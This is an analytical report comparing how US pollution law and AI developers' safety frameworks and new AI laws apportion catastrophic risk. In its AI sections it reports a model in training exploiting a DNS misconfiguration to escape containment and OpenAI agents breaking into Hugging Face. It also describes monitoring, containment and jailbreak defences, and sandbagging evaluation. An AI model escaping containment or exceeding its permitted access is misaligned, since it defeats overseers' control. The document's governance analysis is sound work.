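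EPA now proposes to withdraw those risk-based limits. In 2024, it argued that it could conduct extra reviews because nothing in the law expressly forbade them. In the 2026 proposal, it argues instead that an agency has only the powers Congress gave it. Congress set one deadline for reviewing risk but told EPA to repeat the technology review, so the agency now thinks the law permits only one risk review. *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), identifies a second, independent ground in the proposal, which is that EPA should not have relied on the 2016 toxicity estimate.

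The difference in wording gives EPA's new interpretation some support. But that interpretation would make the second step a much weaker control on risk. If scientists discovered after the review that a pollutant was more dangerous than they had thought, EPA could not conduct another risk review under this provision. It could still tighten the technology standard, but only as far as developments in practices and equipment justified.

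The president may also exempt a source for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply is not available and doing so is in the interests of national security. In July 2025, the administration gave 41 sterilisation facilities two more years to comply with the 2024 rule, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. EPA's March 2026 schedule gives winter 2026 as the date for the final decision on withdrawing the risk-based limits.

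A major source that cuts its emissions below the threshold can become an area source and no longer have to meet the stricter major-source standards. In 2024, EPA required sources of seven especially persistent pollutants to keep meeting those standards after such a change, but Congress repealed that rule in 2025. Supporters of the repeal said it would reward plants for reducing emissions, while opponents feared that emissions would rise again. The threshold leaves a gap in control of the total, because ten sites emitting nine tons each release as much as one emitting 90 tons, but EPA does not have to review the remaining risk from area sources held to the weaker standard.

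Technology reviews can still reduce these sources' emissions. In a fact sheet on chemical manufacturing, EPA (2026) estimates that new rules on leaks and other emissions will cut about 160 tons a year from some 251 area-source facilities. But in February 2026, the agency repealed a 2024 rule that had tightened limits for certain coal-fired power plants. Its April 2026 proposal for the oil and gas industry also raised a dispute about whether a technology review must cover emission points that have never had a limit (Harvard EELP, *EPA Proposes to Limit Its Responsibility to Revise Hazardous Air Pollution Standards*). If it doesn't have to, a plant can comply with every standard while part of its pollution has no limit.

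### Dividing a river's total

American water law also starts with technology, but its second step can divide a total into numerical shares. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who discharges a pollutant from a pipe or similar outlet into a protected river, lake or coastal water needs a permit. The permit first limits the discharge to what suitable treatment technology can achieve. If that limit is not enough to meet the water quality standards, the Act, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin and Dana, requires "any more stringent limitation" necessary to meet them.

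For waters that would still fail the standard, section 303(d) of the Act requires the state to calculate a *total maximum daily load*. This is the largest amount of a pollutant that the water can receive each day and still meet the standard. The state or EPA then divides it:

total load = shares of permitted dischargers + share of runoff and natural sources + margin of safety

Suppose a river can receive 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. The state keeps 10 as a margin and assigns 50 to farm runoff and natural sources, which leaves 40 for two sewage works. The state might give one 25 and the other 15, and their permits would contain limits consistent with these shares.

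This method apportions kilograms the way aviation regulators apportioned accident probabilities. It works because engineers can measure the phosphorus from each pipe and add the amounts together. It also controls growth in the number of sources. Under EPA's permit regulations, if a water already fails its standard and the state has divided the load, a new discharger must show that enough of the load remains available. If the two works have used all 40 kilograms, a third cannot open unless somebody gives up part of a share.

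The division does not guarantee that the river will meet its standard. The Act does not require federal permits for ordinary runoff from fields, so the runoff share depends largely on state programmes and farmers' cooperation. If runoff and natural sources contribute 70 kilograms instead of 50, the river receives 110 kilograms even though both sewage works comply.

EPA's regulations also let a permit require *best management practices* where a numerical limit on a discharge is infeasible. For storm water from city streets, these might include regular sweeping or ponds where dirt can settle. These are design-based requirements, like work practices under the Clean Air Act.

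The second step differs between the two laws. The air review usually estimates the risk that one industry's plants pose to the most exposed person. The water standard applies to the river itself, so pollution from every source affects the result, including sources without permits. A regulator can therefore find that the total is too high before knowing which source is responsible.

### Permits that state only the end result

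A regulator in that position may put the standard for the whole river into every discharger's permit. EPA did something similar in San Francisco, where some sewers carry both sewage and rainwater and can overflow in storms. Besides setting specific requirements, the city's permit banned discharges that "cause or contribute to" a violation of water quality standards. *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*, a summary by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that such conditions make a discharger accountable for the state of the water without specifying what it must do.

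The city challenged these conditions, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 4 March 2025. SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency* records a vote of five to four. EPA may still set limits on what leaves the pipe and impose other specific requirements, but it may not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water that receives the discharge.

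Justice Alito, for the majority, argued that the Act makes EPA responsible for working out the steps each discharger must take. He also relied on the "permit shield", which protects a discharger from liability if it complies with its permit. A condition on the result would defeat this protection, he reasoned, because a city could follow every specific instruction and still face "crushing penalties" (quoted in the Daily Journal) if the water fell below standard.

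Another of his arguments directly concerns apportionment. JURIST's *US Supreme Court sides with San Francisco over EPA in water quality* (2025) reports the majority's objection that these conditions provide no fair way to divide responsibility when several dischargers pollute the same water. Suppose a river can take 10 kilograms of a pollutant a day without breaking the water quality standard, and three cities discharge 4, 4 and 3 kilograms. No city would break the standard alone, but together they exceed the limit by one kilogram. If all three permits require only that the river meet the standard, each city can blame the other two, and none can tell in advance how much it may discharge.

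Justice Barrett, joined by three colleagues, disagreed about what counts as a limitation. According to The Hill, she wrote that limits commonly state a result and leave the recipient to decide how to achieve it. San Francisco's permit allowed only discharges that kept the water up to standard, and the city had to plan how to do so. She also argued that technology-based limits may not protect the water, citing problems with the city's own sewers. She added that permit holders had other ways to raise their concerns.

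Barrett's argument fits most outcome limits, such as a cap on workers' exposure to a chemical. In those cases the result depends on the firm's own conduct, whereas a discharger cannot control what its neighbours put into the river. The majority therefore had good reason to want a specific limit for each permit, but this doesn't settle whether "limitation" in the Act excludes anything else.

The dissent also raises a serious practical concern, because conditions on the end result offered some protection where EPA did not know enough to calculate each discharger's share. Alito answered that the agency has adequate tools to get the information it needs and that "water quality will not suffer" if EPA does what the Act demands (quoted in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). That assumes EPA can do the work accurately and on time. Jones Day (2025),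 another law firm, welcomed the clearer notice for dischargers but warned that the decision could lead EPA to delay or deny permits. About a third of permit renewals were already backlogged, and the firm thought the agency might lose staff.

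## What safeguards do AI capability tiers require?

AI developers have to choose safeguards against catastrophes that have not yet happened. They can test what a model is able to do, but they cannot measure the risk directly, as an inspector can measure emissions from a factory. Several large developers have therefore set *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger stronger required safeguards. A *capability tier* is the range between two thresholds, together with the safeguards required of models in that range. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists features that these policies share, such as plans to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

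Most of these rules are voluntary, and the companies that wrote them also judge their own compliance. The European Union, California and New York have started to turn parts of the practice into law.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the safeguards at each level as those needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

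In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 measures with standards that the measures had to meet. It also published a non-binding description of what it planned to build (Anthropic, 2026). If a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a classifier (a separate model trained to recognise such content) checks the request and scores the answer as the main model writes it. Slower checks follow, in which a cheap model might pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff look for *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around the safeguards) and retrain the classifiers against them. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards for vetted users with a legitimate need.

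The planned ASL-3 measures also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any classifier. Employees need approval for temporary access to the weights, their computers run only approved software, and fake weights serve as bait for intruders.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties, but could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. American biosafety guidance sometimes takes the same precaution with poorly understood microbes.

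Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the standard in version 2.2 of its policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is plausible, but a developer that writes its own standard can relax it just before having to meet it, which a laboratory working under a national licence can't do.

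### What Anthropic promises and what it recommends

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Versions before 3.0 committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

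The policy therefore separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ASL-3 measures | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
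| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection and response | A similar argument that also covers well-funded teams, probably with security that can withstand most state hackers |
| Plausibly being able to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Publish an assessment of the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
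| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development work, test the models' tendencies, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports with external review | A strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious employees up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

The recommendations set goals but don't specify how to meet them. Anthropic says that it dropped fixed lists of controls for future models because the lists had proved "overly rigid", and that it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards will be needed. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

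Anthropic's own plan for known weapons is closer to a design-based requirement. It lists classifiers, controlled access, bounties for people who report jailbreaks, and security measures, and it sets their present strength as a minimum. The company may replace any of them with something at least as robust. The Clean Air Act also allows factories to use substitutes, but a factory must prove to EPA that the substitute works equally well.

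For novel weapons, Anthropic commits to less than it recommends for the industry. It thinks the industry would probably need protection against most state hackers, but promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. It says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally.

Some of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model (one past the threshold for automated AI research) and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It remains free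 to pause in other circumstances.

### Where exactly is a threshold?

Small changes in wording can move a model from one tier to another. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold for novel weapons at significant help to groups such as moderately funded teams with expert support, where the weapons could cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since a revision in May, the model must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, but the weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. A model that speeds up an expert team's work without replacing a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

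The threshold for AI research has been harder to define. Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

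Version 3.4 also excludes a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down equally, so the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue. As a result, two equally capable models could fall on different sides of the threshold because, for example, the supply of chips had changed.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement even after testing. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

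### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a kind of ability only if it can identify a plausible path to severe harm and build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

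Each of the three capability areas has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as something that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as something that could open unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

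OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower limit on what users might achieve. If a model may be deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), evaluators can assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. This resembles judging a failure rate by the upper end of its range, but the limit applies to what the model can do rather than how often it will cause harm.

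Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't define that phrase with a number. For each route to harm, staff choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a minimum result. They might measure how much effort hired attackers need to find a jailbreak, or how quickly engineers can block a new one. The framework suggests many safeguards but only as illustrations, so OpenAI decides case by case how to meet the requirement for misuse.

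To protect High models against theft, OpenAI instead lists required practices, including layered defences, access limited to what each job needs, approval of critical changes by several people, staff on call around the clock and independent audits. These requirements are design-based, but many are broad enough to allow very different levels of protection.

A model at the Critical level also needs sufficient safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But the framework doesn't list any safeguards for this level. Instead, for all three kinds of ability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

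### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any work with the model that did not meet the new requirements.

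Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a wider pause: it had stopped training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes this to the Astra finding and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dated to 2023.

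The new monitoring is more specific than anything in the framework. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a short piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert is about a serious breach and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for an hour if both steps take the full time. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

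On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's published framework had no safeguards for the Critical level at the time, and the company appears not to have published the rewritten version by mid-November.

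OpenAI may not have broken its own rule, because the duty to halt ends when the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework does not require it to publish the full standard first. Some of the work on Astra had met the new internal requirements by August. But outsiders cannot check what OpenAI did against a Critical standard set in advance, as an inspector can check a laboratory against BSL-4.

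### Safeguards for each stage of development

OpenAI has since described parts of its new approach in shorter documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risk. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers already write safety cases. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for now, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve, and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

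OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out safeguards for three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains the model without live internet access, inside restricted environments and separate virtual machines. OpenAI also tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

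Once employees start to use a model for practical work, it may need access to the internet, internal messages and code. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour, system-level controls and real-time monitoring. The monitoring looks especially for attempts to get around security limits or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. The last stage is release to the public.

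According to the same report, the research safeguards failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August targets, deciding to give that order could take up to an hour.

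The scheme combines fixed features, such as training without live internet access, with the goal that the combined protections be sufficient for the model's abilities and access. OpenAI judges at each stage whether they are. The scheme also covers the danger that a model attacks outside systems during training, which a rule on release misses because the harm can happen before the model has any customers.

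### Google DeepMind and the RAND security levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels*. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, defines them for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each level, the company recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

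Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level (SL) describes the attackers that a developer should probably be able to stop:

| Security level | Attackers | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
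| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for its thresholds on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 once a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon would thus be protected against a lone professional, but not necessarily against a criminal group with a million dollars. Anthropic similarly recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help with known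 weapons. Tighter security slows research and costs money, which is a reason to reserve it for models whose theft would matter most to a state.

A RAND level is formally a goal, defined by which attackers should fail to steal the weights. It leaves some freedom in how to stop them. Because attackers adapt, nobody can measure how likely they are to fail. RAND therefore also lists the measures it expects at each level, and an assessor would mostly have to check those, as with a SIL for software.

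Google DeepMind develops safeguards against misuse of a released model for that particular model, instead of specifying a fixed set. It tests them and writes a safety case, which a corporate governance body must find adequate before general release. The 2025 version of its framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the thresholds for AI research.

### Biological weapons assistance under three frameworks

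All three companies have a threshold for a model that helps people without rare expertise to make a biological weapon. The table follows such a model through each framework:

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons with serious catastrophic potential | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
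| Safeguard | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Listed security practices, plus misuse safeguards chosen for the release | Security at about SL2, plus misuse safeguards chosen for the model |
| Evidence demanded | Risk Reports every three to six months, with test results, safeguards and remaining risk | A report on capabilities and a report on how well the safeguards work | A safety case |
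| Decision-maker | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |
| Fixed safeguard or goal? | A fixed minimum, with equivalents allowed | Fixed practices for security, a goal for misuse | A goal in both cases |

The triggers are worded similarly but could classify the same model differently. Suppose an OpenAI model helps biology graduates complete several difficult steps in growing a known pathogen, and a rival's free model already helps just as much. OpenAI would compare the graduates with people who had only the tools available in 2021, so the rival's model would not keep OpenAI's model below the threshold. The rival's model could still affect the safeguards, because OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' releases when it judges whether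 safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic would keep its minimum of ASL-3, but it too may argue that its models add little to a risk other companies have already created. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve.

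The evidence can be detailed but not independent. OpenAI's executives appoint the members of its safety group and can make decisions without its advice, although the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and has significant parts removed from the public version. Another outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether the results are safe. None of the three frameworks requires a public authority to accept the evidence before release, whereas the FAA must do so for an airliner.

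### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers misuse of models for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.

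For each of these risks, the developer normally has to define *risk tiers* based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier above any the model has reached. The developer also has to outline the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. If a model is in the second of three tiers for biological weapons, its developer should already have defined the third and outlined its safeguards. These requirements are stricter than the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines a Critical level but doesn't give the safeguards for it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define tests for each new safety level in advance, because abilities did not fall naturally into discrete levels.

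The Code also requires *acceptance criteria*, the developer's rules for deciding whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. The developer must justify these rules, leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that may fail, and hold back or restrict the model if the risk is too high. It must also name the attackers that its security should stop, including insiders and criminals from outside the company. The Code lists specific security measures, but developers may use others that achieve the same purpose.

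For the most part, the Code sets goals and procedures, and the developer proposes the tiers and criteria. Unlike a voluntary policy, the Code requires the developer to send its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the office has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

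California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prescribes even less about safeguards. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from its own internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't specify any capability thresholds or safeguards. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

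This is management-based regulation, like the rules for American meat processors. It gives a developer a reason to keep its promises, and possibly also to promise less. The companies have also written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the California law and the European Code. The document notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal limits for computing power. Anthropic likewise handles the legal definitions outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore fall outside the legal duty to comply.

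New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it close to California's law, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The two states differ more on reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell California about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York allows 72 hours. New York also sets up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Neither law requires developers to get their safeguards approved before releasing a model.

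## Do AI capability tiers divide up a total risk?

Neither the leading AI developers nor the laws in Europe, California and New York set a total for the catastrophic risk from all models and divide it among the models. Their capability tiers might still have the same effect. Aviation engineers could work out the British accident limit from the 1960s without any record of it, because 100 catastrophic conditions at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour each add up to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. If someone could reconstruct a total from the AI rules in the same way, the tiers would be a case of *implicit apportionment*, in which safeguard rules limit each source's risk as if someone had divided a total, although nobody has stated the total or the shares.

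### A test for implicit apportionment

Every safety rule leaves some risk, so any set of rules results in a total. People still die on roads with a speed limit, for example, but the limit doesn't divide up a permitted number of deaths. Deaths increase with traffic, and nobody has to lower the limit in response. Rules divide up a total risk only if five conditions hold. The table applies these conditions to two cases in which regulators openly divided a total.

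| Condition | Aircraft system failures | Pollutant loads in a river |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can recover a total from the rules | Yes, if the assumed number of 100 conditions is right | Yes, the shares and the safety margin add up to the daily load |
| The residual risks of different sources are comparable | Yes, all are probabilities per flight hour | Yes, all are kilograms of the same pollutant |
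| Requirements tighten enough to offset a greater hazard | Yes, the permitted probability falls as severity rises | Not an issue, since every kilogram counts equally |
| The rules respond to the number of sources and how much people use them | Partly, since the limit is per flight hour and more flying means more accidents | Yes, a new discharger needs an unused part of the load |
| Someone can tighten the rules if the sum is too high | Yes, the aviation authorities | Yes for dischargers with permits, but not for most farm runoff |

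Even these open divisions don't fully meet every condition, so it would be unfair to demand that the AI frameworks do, but the frameworks should come reasonably close.

### What happens inside a tier

A simple model of one source's residual risk helps to show what a tier controls:

r = h × e × f

For misuse of an AI model, the hazard h is the probability that one attempt would lead to a catastrophe if no safeguard stopped it. The exposure e is the number of attempts per year, and f is the fraction of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. The result r is the average number of catastrophes per year. For accidents, e would be the number of times people use the model.

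The numbers in the next table are invented. The safeguards in the lower tier miss 10 per cent of attempts, and those in the higher tier miss 1 per cent.

| Model | Position | Hazard per attempt (h) | Attempts per year (e) | Fraction not stopped (f) | Catastrophes per year (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start of the lower tier | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 per cent | 0.00001 |
| B | Start of the lower tier, more heavily used | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 per cent | 0.0001 |
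| C | Just below the next threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 per cent | 0.0001 |
| D | Just above that threshold | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 per cent | 0.00001 |

Model C has the same safeguards as Model A but is ten times as risky because its abilities are more dangerous. D is barely more capable than C but has a tenth of the risk, because it has crossed the threshold and its developer has had to improve the safeguards. A graph of risk against capability would climb through each tier and drop at each threshold. A and B have the same abilities and safeguards, and B is ten times as risky only because more people try to misuse it.

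Whether the peaks of the saw stay level depends on how much the safeguards improve. If h₁ is the hazard at the top of one tier and h₂ the hazard at the top of the next, and exposure is the same, the second peak is no higher than the first when

f₂ / f₁ ≤ h₁ / h₂

If the hazard grows a hundredfold across the higher tier but the safeguards reduce the fraction that gets through only tenfold, the peak risk rises tenfold. If the possible catastrophes also become larger, h should count expected deaths instead of events, and the safeguards have to improve by more. The highest tier has no peak because no higher threshold ends it, so the risk from models in that tier can keep rising until someone adds one.

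Together the four models cause 0.00022 catastrophes a year, or about one every 4,500 years. If eight more developers release matching models, so that there are three of each kind, the total triples to 0.00066, or about one every 1,500 years, even though all twelve models comply with the rules.

The tripling assumes that each new model attracts its own attackers. If the same attackers spread their attempts over more models, the total might not rise. But they could also look for the model that gives them the best chance. Suppose all 1,300 attempts on the original four models move to C, where an attempt is most likely to succeed. The total becomes 1,300 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.0013 catastrophes a year, about six times what it was, although no model or safeguard has changed. Unlike a factory's emissions, a model's exposure depends partly on how well other companies protect their models. The simple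 sum also leaves out the possibility that one jailbreak works on several developers' models at once.

### Applying the test to the frameworks

To calculate the total risk, an outsider would need to know the severity and probability of the residual risk that each framework permits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One set of criteria covered *risk tolerance*, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining it, and nine scored below 10 per cent. None expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability.

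Some companies did put numbers on severity. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm also includes numbers. Neither company stated an acceptable probability for such an event. An aircraft engineer in the same position would know that a catastrophic failure kills several people, but not that it may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

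Most of the inputs to r were also missing. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1 per cent. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring outside changes that affect the risk, such as attackers becoming more capable.

These scores cover only what companies published, so a company with a numerical limit in an internal document would get no credit for it. The scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write one of the frameworks, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. This is an improvement for anyone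 who wants to add up risks, but the policy's aim for the industry, to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", is not numerical, and Anthropic's reports cover only its own models.

xAI has moved in a similar direction. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers have changed their safety frameworks, quotes a later xAI text that applies acceptance criteria, with a safety margin, to each risk and to "the overall systemic risk". This is presumably the combined risk from xAI's own models, as under the European Code of Practice.

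Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that capability thresholds can imply a risk tolerance. A company that requires new safeguards at one level of ability has, in effect, accepted the risk just below it, so one could argue that it has set a limit without writing it down. But a regulator can't add up these limits, because only the companies could estimate them, if even they could. Stelling and colleagues similarly complain that outsiders find it hard to challenge an implicit tolerance or to notice when a company relaxes it.

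There is also little reason to think that tiers that sound equal leave equal risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may accidentally tolerate more risk from one capability than from another. They also observe that companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that harm is, which can make a threshold too strict or too lenient. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, many frameworks do not explicitly connect capabilities to their possible real-world effects.

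Differences between companies add to the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies differ in how they define their tiers, how often they test and how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that the Korean company Naver retests its models every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on committing to a schedule. If a company tests late, a model's capabilities can rise well past a threshold before the company improves its safeguards.

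One framework contains a rule that would make the tiers comparable. Its developer had promised not to release a model that reached the "high" level. According to *Silent Revision*, the company later allowed release if safeguards reduce the risk "to that of a moderate or lower model", and disclosed the change in its log. The new rule is weaker than a ban on release, but taken literally it requires a "high" model with safeguards to pose no more risk than a model in the tier below. The rule only works if someone defines the lower level, and Stelling and colleagues criticise Meta for aiming at "moderate levels" of risk without saying what counts as moderate.

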